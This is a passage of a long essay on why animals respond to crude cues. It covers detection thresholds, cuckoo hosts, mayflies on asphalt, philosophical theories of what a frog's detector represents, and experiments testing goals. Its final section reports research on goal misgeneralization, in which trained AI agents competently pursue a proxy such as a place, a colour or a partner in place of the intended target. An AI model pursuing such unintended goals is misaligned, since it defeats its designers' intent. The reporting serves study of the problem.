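| 95% | 9.45 | 9.50 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 9% | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
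| 5% | −0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | −0.89 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When a cue is 95 per cent reliable, a perfect detector would add only about half a per cent to the payoff. Selection will work against sharper eyes if their drawbacks exceed 0.05 per encounter. The gain from perfect detection is largest near the balance point and shrinks again when targets become very rare. It also depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a false alarm lost the animal 100 instead of 1, always responding at 95 per cent reliability would yield only 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. A perfect detector would more than double this, so better discrimination can be worthwhile when mistakes are rare but very harmful.

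Cues also vary in strength, so an animal needs a threshold. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model cue strength as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centres on 0 when the target is absent and on *y* when it is present, so a larger *y* means a better sensor. With the payoffs above, the best threshold is

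*t* = *y*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)*C* / (*pB*)] / *y*.

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second moves the threshold so that the animal makes more of the less harmful error. If *p* is 0.5, *B* is 10, *C* is 1 and *y* is 2, the threshold is −0.15. The animal then misses fewer than 2 per cent of targets but responds 56 per cent of the time when there is no target. No other threshold would give it a greater average net benefit, even though responding this often looks careless. Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain and coughing in *The smoke detector principle*, where a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger may be catastrophic.

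Raising *y* to 3 cuts false alarms to 23 per cent but raises the average payoff only from 4.64 to 4.83. Turner and colleagues' main result is that the best threshold depends on the difference between the losses from the two errors, on a logarithmic scale, while the best investment in the sensor depends on the sum of those losses relative to the burden of running it. That burden can be substantial, since a blowfly's retina uses 8 per cent of the fly's energy. The model leaves out learning and the conflicts that arise when one organ serves several tasks.

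### Other causes and how to test them

Finer perception takes time as well as energy. A fly that waited to identify every looming object would sometimes escape too late. If lack of time limits discrimination, animals should make fewer mistakes when an experimenter gives them longer to inspect an object and waiting does them no harm. Researchers could test the effect of energy demands by comparing related species in which the same mistake does different amounts of harm.

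Selection also cannot spread a better filter if no mutation has produced one. Researchers can look for useful inherited variation by breeding from the most discriminating animals for several generations. If their descendants discriminate no better, such variation is probably scarce.

If one kind of error does more harm than the other, we should expect a different result. When misses become more dangerous, an animal that lowers its threshold for responding should miss less often but raise more false alarms. A better sensor could reduce both errors, so an experimenter has to count both to distinguish a lower threshold from a better sensor.

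A preference may also be older than the signal that now exploits it. Biologists call such a preference a pre-existing sensory bias. The frogs that prefer calls with an extra sound taken from another species may be an example. If several related species lack the sound but share the preference, their common ancestor may have had the preference first. The ancestor may instead have had both, and some of its descendants may have lost the sound, so biologists need to reconstruct the history of both traits. When a preference for red mates might come from a preference for red food, they can also check whether the two preferences vary together across populations.

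### Cuckoos in the nest

A cue can become less reliable when another species evolves to produce it. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of small birds. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female removes one host egg and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, while still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs out. The hosts feed it for about five weeks, and it grows to six times their weight.

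Some cuckoo eggs closely resemble the host's, so a bird that tries to remove the foreign egg may remove its own. Davies and his colleagues estimated how many of its own eggs a reed warbler would have left under each policy:

| Policy | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject the odd egg | 3.6 | 1.75 |

With a cuckoo egg in the nest, a rejecting warbler picks the right egg 70 per cent of the time. It keeps 2.5 of its three eggs on average, because it cracks some in the process, and 0.7 × 2.5 is 1.75. In the other 30 per cent of cases, the cuckoo survives and destroys the brood. The warbler also makes mistakes when there is no cuckoo egg, which reduces 4 to 3.6. If *q* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting pays when

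1.75*q* + 3.6(1 − *q*) > 4(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 19 per cent.

Cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of nests at Davies's study sites in 1985, in 9 per cent in 1986, and in about 6 per cent across Britain. Accepting an egg is therefore usually the better policy, and the warblers accepted 97 per cent of model eggs that resembled their own. When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56 per cent. A cuckoo at the nest makes a foreign egg more likely, though it doesn't help the warblers tell eggs apart. As cuckoos became scarcer at one fen over a decade, the share of nests where warblers rejected eggs unlike their own fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies thinks this was too fast for genetic change and that individual birds adjusted their behaviour.

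Other hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Dunnocks lay plain turquoise eggs but accept the cuckoo's spotted brown ones. These hosts may not yet have evolved a defence, or rejecting eggs may do them more harm than good. Evidence from cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, supports the first explanation. Cowbirds spread through North America as people cleared forests. Grassland and scrub species with a long history of cowbirds reject more eggs than forest species that met them recently. Among the old hosts, the species that a cowbird chick harms most also reject more eggs, but the new hosts show no such pattern. This suggests a delay in adaptation, though it does not show whether the necessary mutations were missing or selection was slow.

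A stable mixture of accepting and rejecting hosts is also possible. As rejecting hosts spread, cuckoos decline, and once cuckoos are rare enough, rejecting no longer benefits the host. Davies concludes that some hosts are probably still adapting while others have reached this balance.

### Why reject an egg and feed the chick?

Hosts that reject odd eggs often accept a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. The biologist Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993). Hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch contains a cuckoo egg, it also contains their own, so they learn to accept both. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a bird that learned from it would accept only cuckoos and reject its own young in later broods.

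Suppose a warbler has three broods of four chicks, cuckoos take one nest in five, and rejecting a cuckoo chick saves enough effort to raise one extra chick. A bird that accepts every chick raises 3 × 0.8 × 4 = 9.6 young on average. A bird that learns what its chicks look like from a first brood without a cuckoo raises 4 + 2 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 10.8. But one learner in five has a cuckoo in its first nest, learns to reject its own chicks, and raises none, so learners average only 8.64. Accepting every chick therefore works better, even though some birds spend weeks feeding a cuckoo.

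The argument applies only to learned recognition, as *Ejecting chick cheats* points out, and some hosts do reject foreign chicks. Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, proposed that hosts might discriminate against foreign chicks without recognizing them, for instance by abandoning any brood that stays in the nest too long. Reed warblers reportedly desert about 15 per cent of cuckoo chicks.

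### A chick that sounds like a brood

One cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers, which the hosts' acceptance of it does not explain alone. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998, *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*) tested whether a chick's size was enough to explain this. They gave reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo, and the warblers fed it less than they would feed a cuckoo.

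The cuckoo chick gets extra food by calling rapidly. One reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a brood about 3.6 times, while a single cuckoo calls 5.6 times. When the researchers played the calls of either a cuckoo or a warbler brood beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they fed a cuckoo. Playing the calls of a single warbler chick beside natural broods did not increase feeding, so extra noise alone does not explain the result. Rapid calling is normally a sign that several chicks need food, but a cuckoo can produce it alone.

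The cuckoo's red mouth seemed an equally good candidate for a supernormal stimulus. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, but the parents gave these nestlings no more food than others.

Cuckoo begging calls do not make every host feed more either. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played hour-long recordings beside barn swallow nests in China, where cuckoos rarely use this host. Both parents fed their young less when they heard cuckoo chicks raised by reed warblers than when they heard swallow chicks or no recording. Males also fed less when they heard a cuckoo raised by swallows, but that recording came from a single chick. The size of the effect is uncertain because the cuckoo recordings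 were quieter than the swallow recordings and the silent test always came first.

### Beer bottles and asphalt

People can also break the link between a cue and its target. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) defines an ecological trap as a case where environmental change causes animals to choose harmful habitats. Biologists often use "evolutionary trap" for the wider group, which includes harmful choices of mates.

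Male Australian jewel beetles fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts how, in September 1981, two entomologists in Western Australia saw males trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. They set out more bottles, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. According to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), six males mounted the bottles and none left until the researchers moved them. One stayed while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so beer did not attract the beetles.

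In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that the male beetles responded to the colour of the glass and the reflections from its small bumps. This is plausible, but they did not test the features separately. A better experiment would compare smooth and bumpy bottles of the same size and brightness in several colours.

The evidence on mayflies is stronger. Light reflected from a smooth, dark surface such as water vibrates mostly horizontally, and many water insects use this polarization to find water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six species swarm, mate and lay eggs over a road beside a Hungarian creek. They then laid test sheets on the road and repeatedly counted the insects landing on a 10-centimetre square in 30 seconds. The table gives the totals.

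| Mayfly species | Counts | Shiny black plastic | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 14 | 530 | shiny white plastic 10; aluminium foil 4 |
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 10 | 217 | slightly shiny black cloth 38; matt white cloth 3 |
| *Epeorus silvicola* | 5 | 241 | matt black cloth 1; matt white cloth 0 |

Shiny white plastic and matt black cloth both attracted few insects, so neither shine nor darkness was enough on its own. The slightly shiny black cloth, which polarized light weakly, attracted an intermediate number. On the road, mayflies gathered over the smoothest, darkest patches. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those she lays on asphalt die.

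Bridges make the problem worse because females flying upstream to lay eggs can turn off at a bridge and follow the road instead (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017, *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*).

### Can populations evolve out of a trap?

Losing thousands of eggs should create strong selection for better choices. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* argues that traps should therefore be short-lived, unless the animals' use of the cue is canalized, meaning that it develops in much the same way despite genetic and environmental differences. Selection would then have little variation to act on, and the trap could persist while the population collapses.

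Moths provide evidence that a response can evolve. Spindle ermine moths from brightly lit towns reportedly fly to light less than others of their species. *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* (Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues, 2024) links this change to differences in wing form. The moths may therefore have become less mobile rather than better at recognizing lamps. If so, they avoid some of the danger of artificial light but may be worse at finding mates or food.

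Mayflies cannot escape so easily by weakening their response to polarized light, because they need it to find water. They would have to evolve a further check to distinguish a road from a creek. Learning will not help a female that lays all her eggs at once on asphalt. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps offer only one opportunity to respond, and that natural selection often cannot keep pace with human-caused changes.

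*Trapped by habitat choice* reports an evolutionary experiment on ecological traps and argues that they can be very stable when genes directly determine habitat choice. They should be less stable when young animals come to prefer the habitat where they grow up, because a few may end up in the better habitat by accident, and their offspring will prefer it.

A population can shrink at first even when it adapts successfully, because animals without the useful variant die or fail to breed. In Hale and colleagues' model, traps do most harm when they are attractive, make up much of the available habitat and greatly reduce survival or reproduction. People can sometimes make the cue reliable again instead of waiting for evolution. For example, lights placed near the water under a bridge can draw insects down to lay their eggs there rather than on the road.

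### Is the cue really crude?

A cue may seem crude only because people would use a different one. Horizontal polarization helps mayflies find water from the air, even at dusk. Farkas, Száz and colleagues (2016), in *Mayflies are least attracted to vertical polarization*, argue that it also keeps them over open water, since light from the edges is unpolarized or polarized in other directions. Before roads and plastic sheets existed, few dry surfaces would have looked so much like water to a mayfly. Natural tar seeps did, but most mayflies presumably never encountered one.

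Researchers could test whether a better cue was available by measuring how targets differ from other objects in an animal's natural surroundings and which of those differences the animal can sense. They could then compare the animal's choices with those of the best possible rule. If the animal's cue performs almost as well as that rule, it may seem crude to humans but is close to the best cue available to the animal.

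For mayflies, this defence is weaker at close range than at a distance. Females touch the asphalt several times before laying, and dry asphalt must feel different from water. They probably have information that could prevent the mistake, but they lay anyway. Their ancestors would have gained little from checking by touch, because a surface that looked like water from above was nearly always wet.

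## Mistake, reflex or faithful pursuit of the cue

When a mayfly lays her eggs on dry asphalt, she may have mistaken the road for a creek. She may also have no aim and release her eggs as a reflex in response to polarized light. Or she may be looking for a surface that polarizes light, in which case she has made no mistake, because asphalt does this very well.

The same three readings fit a gull chick that pecks at a red shoe. If the peck is a mistake, the chick is seeking food, which pecking evolved to obtain, and mistakes the shoe for a source of it. If the peck is a reflex, the chick is seeking nothing, and the colour merely triggers a movement. If the peck is pursuit of the cue, the chick is seeking something red to peck and succeeds.

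The three readings differ on what has gone wrong. If the chick is mistaken, better information should help it. If it is pursuing red things, sharper eyesight would only make it better at finding them, including red shoes. If its response is a reflex, the response can be harmful but not mistaken.

### What is the frog snapping at?

Philosophers have argued about these readings mainly using the example of a frog, which snaps at a small dark pellet as well as at a fly. In both cases, a state of its visual system, labelled R here, triggers the snap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys the dispute over what R represents. The table shows what the two main answers imply about the same snaps.

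| The frog snaps at | If R means "food here" | If R means "small, dark, moving thing here" |
|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct |
| a pellet | error | correct |
| an experimenter's hand, after brain damage | error | error |

If R represented whatever causes it, a pellet that triggered R would be part of R's meaning, and no frog could ever be wrong. Many philosophers therefore hold that what R represents depends on its function, meaning what natural selection favoured the frog's detector for doing.

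The American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that this leaves the question open. Suppose flies were the only small, dark, moving things where frogs evolved. A frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of descendants. We would then have no reason, based on selection, to prefer one description of the detector's function to the other. Staddon's two gulls, one preferring eggs of normal size and the other the largest egg available, were in the same position until a zoologist presented them with a giant dummy egg.

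By far the most common reply, according to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction. Two features can always occur together even though only one of them explains why a trait spread. Hearts, for example, pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping, not for thumping.

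This answers Fodor's general point but does not settle the case of the frog, because both features of the fly mattered. The frog caught the fly because the fly was small, dark and moving, and benefited because the fly was food. The philosopher Karen Neander gives the example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favoured the gene for every one of these steps. Anyone proposing a theory of what R represents has to choose a step and justify the choice.

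*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer Fodor and concludes that some of the most important objections to such theories still have no satisfactory answer.

### What feeds the frog and what its eye detects

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan chooses the step at which the frog gets fed. She looks at the signal's consumer, the system that uses the signal to catch and swallow prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. On her account, R therefore means "frog food here" and a snap at a pellet is a mistake, even though the frog's eye cannot detect whether anything is nutritious.

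In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same analysis to vervet monkeys. One alarm call makes them run into trees, another makes them look up and a third makes them look down. Each call represents the danger for which that response is appropriate: a leopard, an eagle or a snake.

One objection to Millikan's account is that it makes R's meaning too specific. A frog didn't benefit from eating an infected fly, or from snapping while a crow stood beside it, so R would seem to mean "uninfected food here, with no crow nearby". A defender can reply that explanations normally leave out such conditions, as when we say that a key opened a door without adding that the lock wasn't jammed.

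The philosopher Paul Pietroski made a more serious objection in 1992 with an invented species, the kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means roughly "no snorf this way". Yet a modern kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag among them.

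Millikan accepts this consequence and replies that animals must be able to represent properties they cannot sense, since a tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious. Carolyn Price, who holds a similar theory, adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But wanting to watch a sunrise is reason enough to climb, and it also explains why the kimu walk to the flag, while a wish to avoid snorf doesn't. The pursuit reading is clearly right for the kimu, but Pietroski could stipulate that they enjoy red, and nobody can stipulate what a frog enjoys.

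Neander chooses the step at which the eye responds. Selection can favour a detector only for responses it can make. No frog's eye ever responded to nutritional value, so R means something like "small, dark, moving thing here". She treats the toad the same way. Egan (2020) reports in *Content is pragmatic* that Neander takes the toad's T5.2 cells, which fire at worm-like bars, to represent a moving worm-like stimulus at a certain place.

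Neander's critics worried that her account leaves no room for error, because it makes a frog's snap at a pellet correct. She answers that frogs with certain brain damage try to catch a hand or even their own legs, and that those snaps are errors on her account too (last row of the table). Another worry is that the eye also responds to light on the retina, so R might represent only the light. She replies that the eye responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round.

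Neander's account fits research on vision better than Millikan's does, because it assigns R the features the cells respond to. But it doesn't show that the pursuit reading is correct. A frog could accurately see a pellet as a small, dark, moving thing and still be mistaken in snapping at it, because it wanted food.

### Learning and wanting

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning might decide the matter. He discussed ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down along the earth's magnetic field to the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. One can say that they misjudged where the oxygen was low, or that they followed the magnetic field without error. Dretske conceded that nothing decides between these descriptions when an organism has only one way of finding its target.

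In 1986 he therefore proposed that a state represents the distant target only if the animal can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A week-old gull chick recognizes its parents by sight and by voice, and could presumably learn other signs of them. These signs have the parent in common, so we can reasonably say that the chick is tracking the parent and not one particular patch. By this standard, a hatchling's first peck at a shoe is not a mistake, but an older chick's might be.

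Barry Loewer objected that because an animal stops learning when it dies, one can then list every cue it ever used and say that its state represented "this cue or that cue". The proposal also implies that an unlearned response can never be wrong. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for all representation, but still required it for the kind that explains behaviour. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories based on an animal's past, like Dretske's, have persistent trouble combining a definite meaning with the possibility of error.

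David Papineau's theory starts from desires. It holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it, and that a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the desire. Critics object that people may want sex without wanting babies, although selection presumably favoured the desire largely because it produced babies. People can also have desires that nobody has had before, which selection cannot have favoured. Papineau can reply that new desires combine ideas that already have a meaning from older desires, but he then has to explain which desires work in this way.

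Papineau accepts that there may be no definite answer for frogs, because he thinks they lack separate beliefs and desires. This is debatable, since frogs have some states that inform them and others that motivate them. Toads give his view some support, because the activity of their T5.2 cells depends on both what is in front of them and how hungry they are.

### Is there a fact to find?

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, doubts that any deeper fact decides such cases. He imagines a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Some Panamanian coins have the same size, weight and metal, so the machine would work just as well in Panama. There the Panamanian coin would be the right one and the quarter a fake, although nothing inside the machine had changed. What the machine detects depends on its job, and if two descriptions of that job fit equally well, neither is the true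 one. Dennett thinks this also applies to frogs, and even to people.

Fodor and others reply that a machine's states get their meanings from its owners, whereas people's thoughts have meanings of their own. Dennett answers that natural selection built people too, and that there are no instructions to settle what their states are for. Whoever is right about people, Fodor's objection is weaker for frogs, which can't tell us what they mean.

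*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that Dennett sometimes writes as if we were free to choose whether to explain a thing by its beliefs and desires. Chemical explanations rest on wider and deeper principles and can be more precise, so an explanation in terms of goals ought to offer something that a mechanical one lacks. It does when an animal reaches the same result in many different ways, because the movements then share a goal but no single mechanism. If one circuit produces every snap, a goal adds little to the explanation, which is a good argument for reading the snap as a reflex.

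Some philosophers, including Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, go further and argue that such simple states don't represent anything. Mann and Pain reply that they overlook the difference between things that merely vary together, as tree rings do with rainfall, and things that have the function of matching something else. A frog's detector has such a function, so one can ask whether it has performed that function correctly.

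The British philosopher Nicholas Shea has tried to find the missing fact in how we explain an animal's success. He starts with a task, an outcome that the animal produces in varied conditions and that selection, learning or the animal's own survival has helped to preserve. He then looks for the correlation that most directly explains how the animal performs the task. In the frog, R correlates with both small black things and flying food. We can explain the frog's feeding by the small black things only if we add that such things near frogs are usually food, while the flying food explains it without this further step. Shea therefore concludes that R represents flying food.

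Egan objects that this explanation is more direct only because Shea has already described the task as getting nutrients. Shea holds that causal relations are objective, whatever a theorist prefers. Egan agrees, but points out that R's correlations with flies, food and small dark things are equally objective. She regards "R represents food" as a convenient summary of some of these correlations, and she thinks a full explanation could do without it.

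Neander argues in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that views of this kind, under pressure, tend to turn into one of the positions they were meant to replace, such as the view that there are no mental contents at all. Egan may be able to accept that for frogs. Egan's criticism of Shea seems right in any case, because describing the task as "catch small dark things" would make the other correlation the direct one.

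### Turning the readings into tests

Theories based on evolutionary history have the odd implication that an exact copy of a frog, formed by chance, would represent nothing because it had no ancestors. It would still snap at the same things as the original, so no experiment on behaviour could decide between Millikan and Neander. Experiments can show what guides an animal now, which is a separate and easier question.

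The British psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed the best-known test. In a 1981 study by him and Christopher Adams, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then gave some rats the pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards, so that they came to dislike the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those that disliked the pellets pressed less. They had not had a bad experience with the lever itself, so they must have connected pressing with the pellets and taken into account that they no longer wanted them. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing anyway, which psychologists call a habit.

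Researchers can also check whether an animal finds a new way to reach the same goal. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger gave domestic chicks a food bowl that retreated twice as fast as they approached and came closer when they moved away. The chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it, but they kept running after it. This suggests that the sight of food directly triggers approach, although the chicks may instead have wanted the food and been unable to learn such an unnatural way of getting it.

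Other animals have pursued a cue more flexibly. Neil Peterson reported in 1960 that ducklings that had imprinted on a moving object learned to peck a key that brought it into view. Thomas Collett found that toads will walk round a fence to reach a mealworm behind it. In the 1960s Piet Sevenster trained male sticklebacks to swim through a ring by showing them a rival each time they did so.

The sticklebacks' success is hard to reconcile with the mistake reading. If a male attacks because he wants a territory without rivals, it is strange that he works to bring one into view. He may instead seek the fight itself, as Lorenz supposed animals in general do, or he may just want to monitor the rival.

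Two further tests are simpler. An animal that seeks a target should stop seeking once it has the target, and should prefer the target to a mere cue when it can see both side by side. The table lists the results of all four tests for five animals, with "Not measured" where none of the experiments described so far provides a result.

| Animal | Outcome loses its value | New means to the same end | Stops once it has the target | Choice between cue and target |
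|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull chick | not measured | not measured | pecks less when well fed | not measured: the red rod beat a lifelike head, but neither gave food |
| Stickleback | not measured | swims through a ring to see a rival | not measured | not measured |
| Egg-rolling goose | not measured | not measured | keeps pulling when the egg has gone | prefers some abnormal eggs to normal ones |
| Toad | not measured | walks round a fence to reach prey | hunts little when full | not measured |
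| Imprinted gosling | not measured | ducklings peck a key to see the object | ducklings stop calling when their "mother" quacks | leaves a turkey hen for a person, but may follow a flying goose |

The goose's pull comes closest to a reflex, since it continues even after she loses the egg. This applies only to the pull, as nobody has shown whether she would stop looking for eggs if retrieving them no longer benefited her. The gosling and its relatives provide the best evidence of a goal, because they walk, swim, wait and perform a newly learned action to get near the same object. Their goal is to get near the object they imprinted on, whether or not it is a goose.

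The results for hunger are weaker than they look. A full toad may ignore worms because it no longer wants food, or because a full stomach damps the circuit that triggers hunting. Toads also refuse bees after being stung, but this doesn't show that they anticipate what a snap will bring. The sting came directly after the snap, so it could have just weakened the toad's response to bees.

A devaluation test would be most useful for the gull chick. An experimenter could let chicks get sardines by pecking at a model bill, then make some of them ill after they eat sardines elsewhere, and finally offer all of them the bill without food. The table below shows what each kind of chick should do.

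| Event | Chick that seeks food | Chick that seeks red things | Chick that reacts according to past rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecking a red shoe brings nothing | pecks the shoe less | keeps pecking | pecks the shoe less |
| Sardines make the chick ill, away from any bill | pecks the bill less at once | keeps pecking | keeps pecking at first |

Gull chicks learn to ignore models that never feed them. This counts against a fixed desire for red things, unless the chicks are just tiring of familiar models. But it doesn't show that they seek food, because the chick in the last column learns the same lesson, and only the illness distinguishes that chick from one that seeks food.

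### Success at what?

When the chick pecks the red shoe, it succeeds if its task is to peck something red but fails if its task is to get fed. Both descriptions fit the same peck, so whether the chick has made an error depends on which task we mean.

A description in terms of cues predicts a hatchling's behaviour better than one in terms of food, but the reverse is true for a chick several days old. "Peck red things" predicts the pecks at shoes and cherries, but not those at a black patch or a plain yellow bill. "Get fed" predicts that the chick will learn to prefer whatever feeds it, but not that it will start by pecking at shoes.

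Suppose we settle on "get fed". The failure with the shoe can still have two causes. The chick may have the wrong goal, red things instead of food, or it may have the right goal and recognize food badly. A simple sum shows why its first pecks can't tell us which. Let the strength of pecking be

*v* × *p*,

where *v* is how much the chick values what it seeks and *p* is how likely it takes the object to be to provide it. A chick that values food at 10 and treats a red object as 90 per cent likely to provide it pecks with a strength of 9. A chick that values red things at 9 and recognizes them with certainty also pecks with a strength of 9. The numbers can match for every object the chick meets, as long as neither its values nor its expectations change.

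Experience can distinguish poor recognition from a wrong goal, because better information should correct the first but not the second. If the task of Portielje's tiger heron was to breed, the bird probably had a wrong goal, since it could evidently tell its mate from its keeper and still preferred the keeper.

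## Trained agents that pursue a colour, a shape or a place

Researchers can train the same artificial agent hundreds of times and change one detail each time, whereas they can't raise the same tiger heron again with a different keeper. In reinforcement learning, a score called the reward guides the agent's training. The designer decides what earns the reward and knows which features accompanied it.

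### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The levels varied widely during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

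An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers measured how often such an agent would run into an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the real coin may have attracted them slightly.

When the agent ran to the end, it could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. Its network had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. The actor's behaviour therefore fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", so it may be wrong to assume that such an agent has a single goal.

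In another game, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers then moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and these agents still relied on place unless the region was quite large.

To test whether an agent would follow colour or shape, researchers trained one to reach a yellow diagonal line in random positions, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This choice is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training favoured one aim over the other.

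The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. These icons, like Lorenz's bathing suit, matched the cue but were not the target.

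Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a misdirected goal from a loss of competence. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for a particular place, and how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule with no goal. In a small grid maze, a path to the goal's former location was almost certainly goal-directed by this measure, while a memorized route that broke down when the starting point moved had a 7 per cent chance of being goal-directed. But the researchers constructed these paths to illustrate each case, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

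### Following the wrong guide

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term by a system's capabilities and behaviour in a new situation. The system must be capable of the intended task, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour must fit some other task, which it performs well. It need not contain a goal or want anything. This is close to Dennett's view that we attribute goals to a thing when doing so explains its behaviour.

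In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner visited them in the correct order, so the agent could succeed by following it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order. The agent kept following, lost points at each wrong sphere, and ended with a lower score than if it had done nothing, even though its score was part of its input.

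Like the mayflies that touch dry asphalt before laying, the agent had information that could have prevented the mistake. Presumably it had rarely needed that information in training, because following its partner worked. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it became less competent and got stuck near the edge of the map, which did less harm.

A simpler game shows how the length of training episodes can produce a wrong goal. The agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields, which destroy monsters. Shah and colleagues trained some agents in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In a 200-step test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favouring shields over apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they switched to apples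 once the monsters were gone.

Gopher, a large language model, made a comparable error without any change to its weights. The researchers prompted it with ten example dialogues in which it requested two unknown numbers from a user and then did a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you don't know" and the rule "ask something before answering".

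### What an agent detects as yellow

The test with the yellow gem had a flaw. The agent received a shrunken image of the maze, in which lines disappeared about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze with pure colours and shapes that stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. Their first agent still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

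They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced this difference to how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, a green line does not appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red detects only the gem. The agents that chose the line seem to be the ones that rely on the green grid, where both objects appear.

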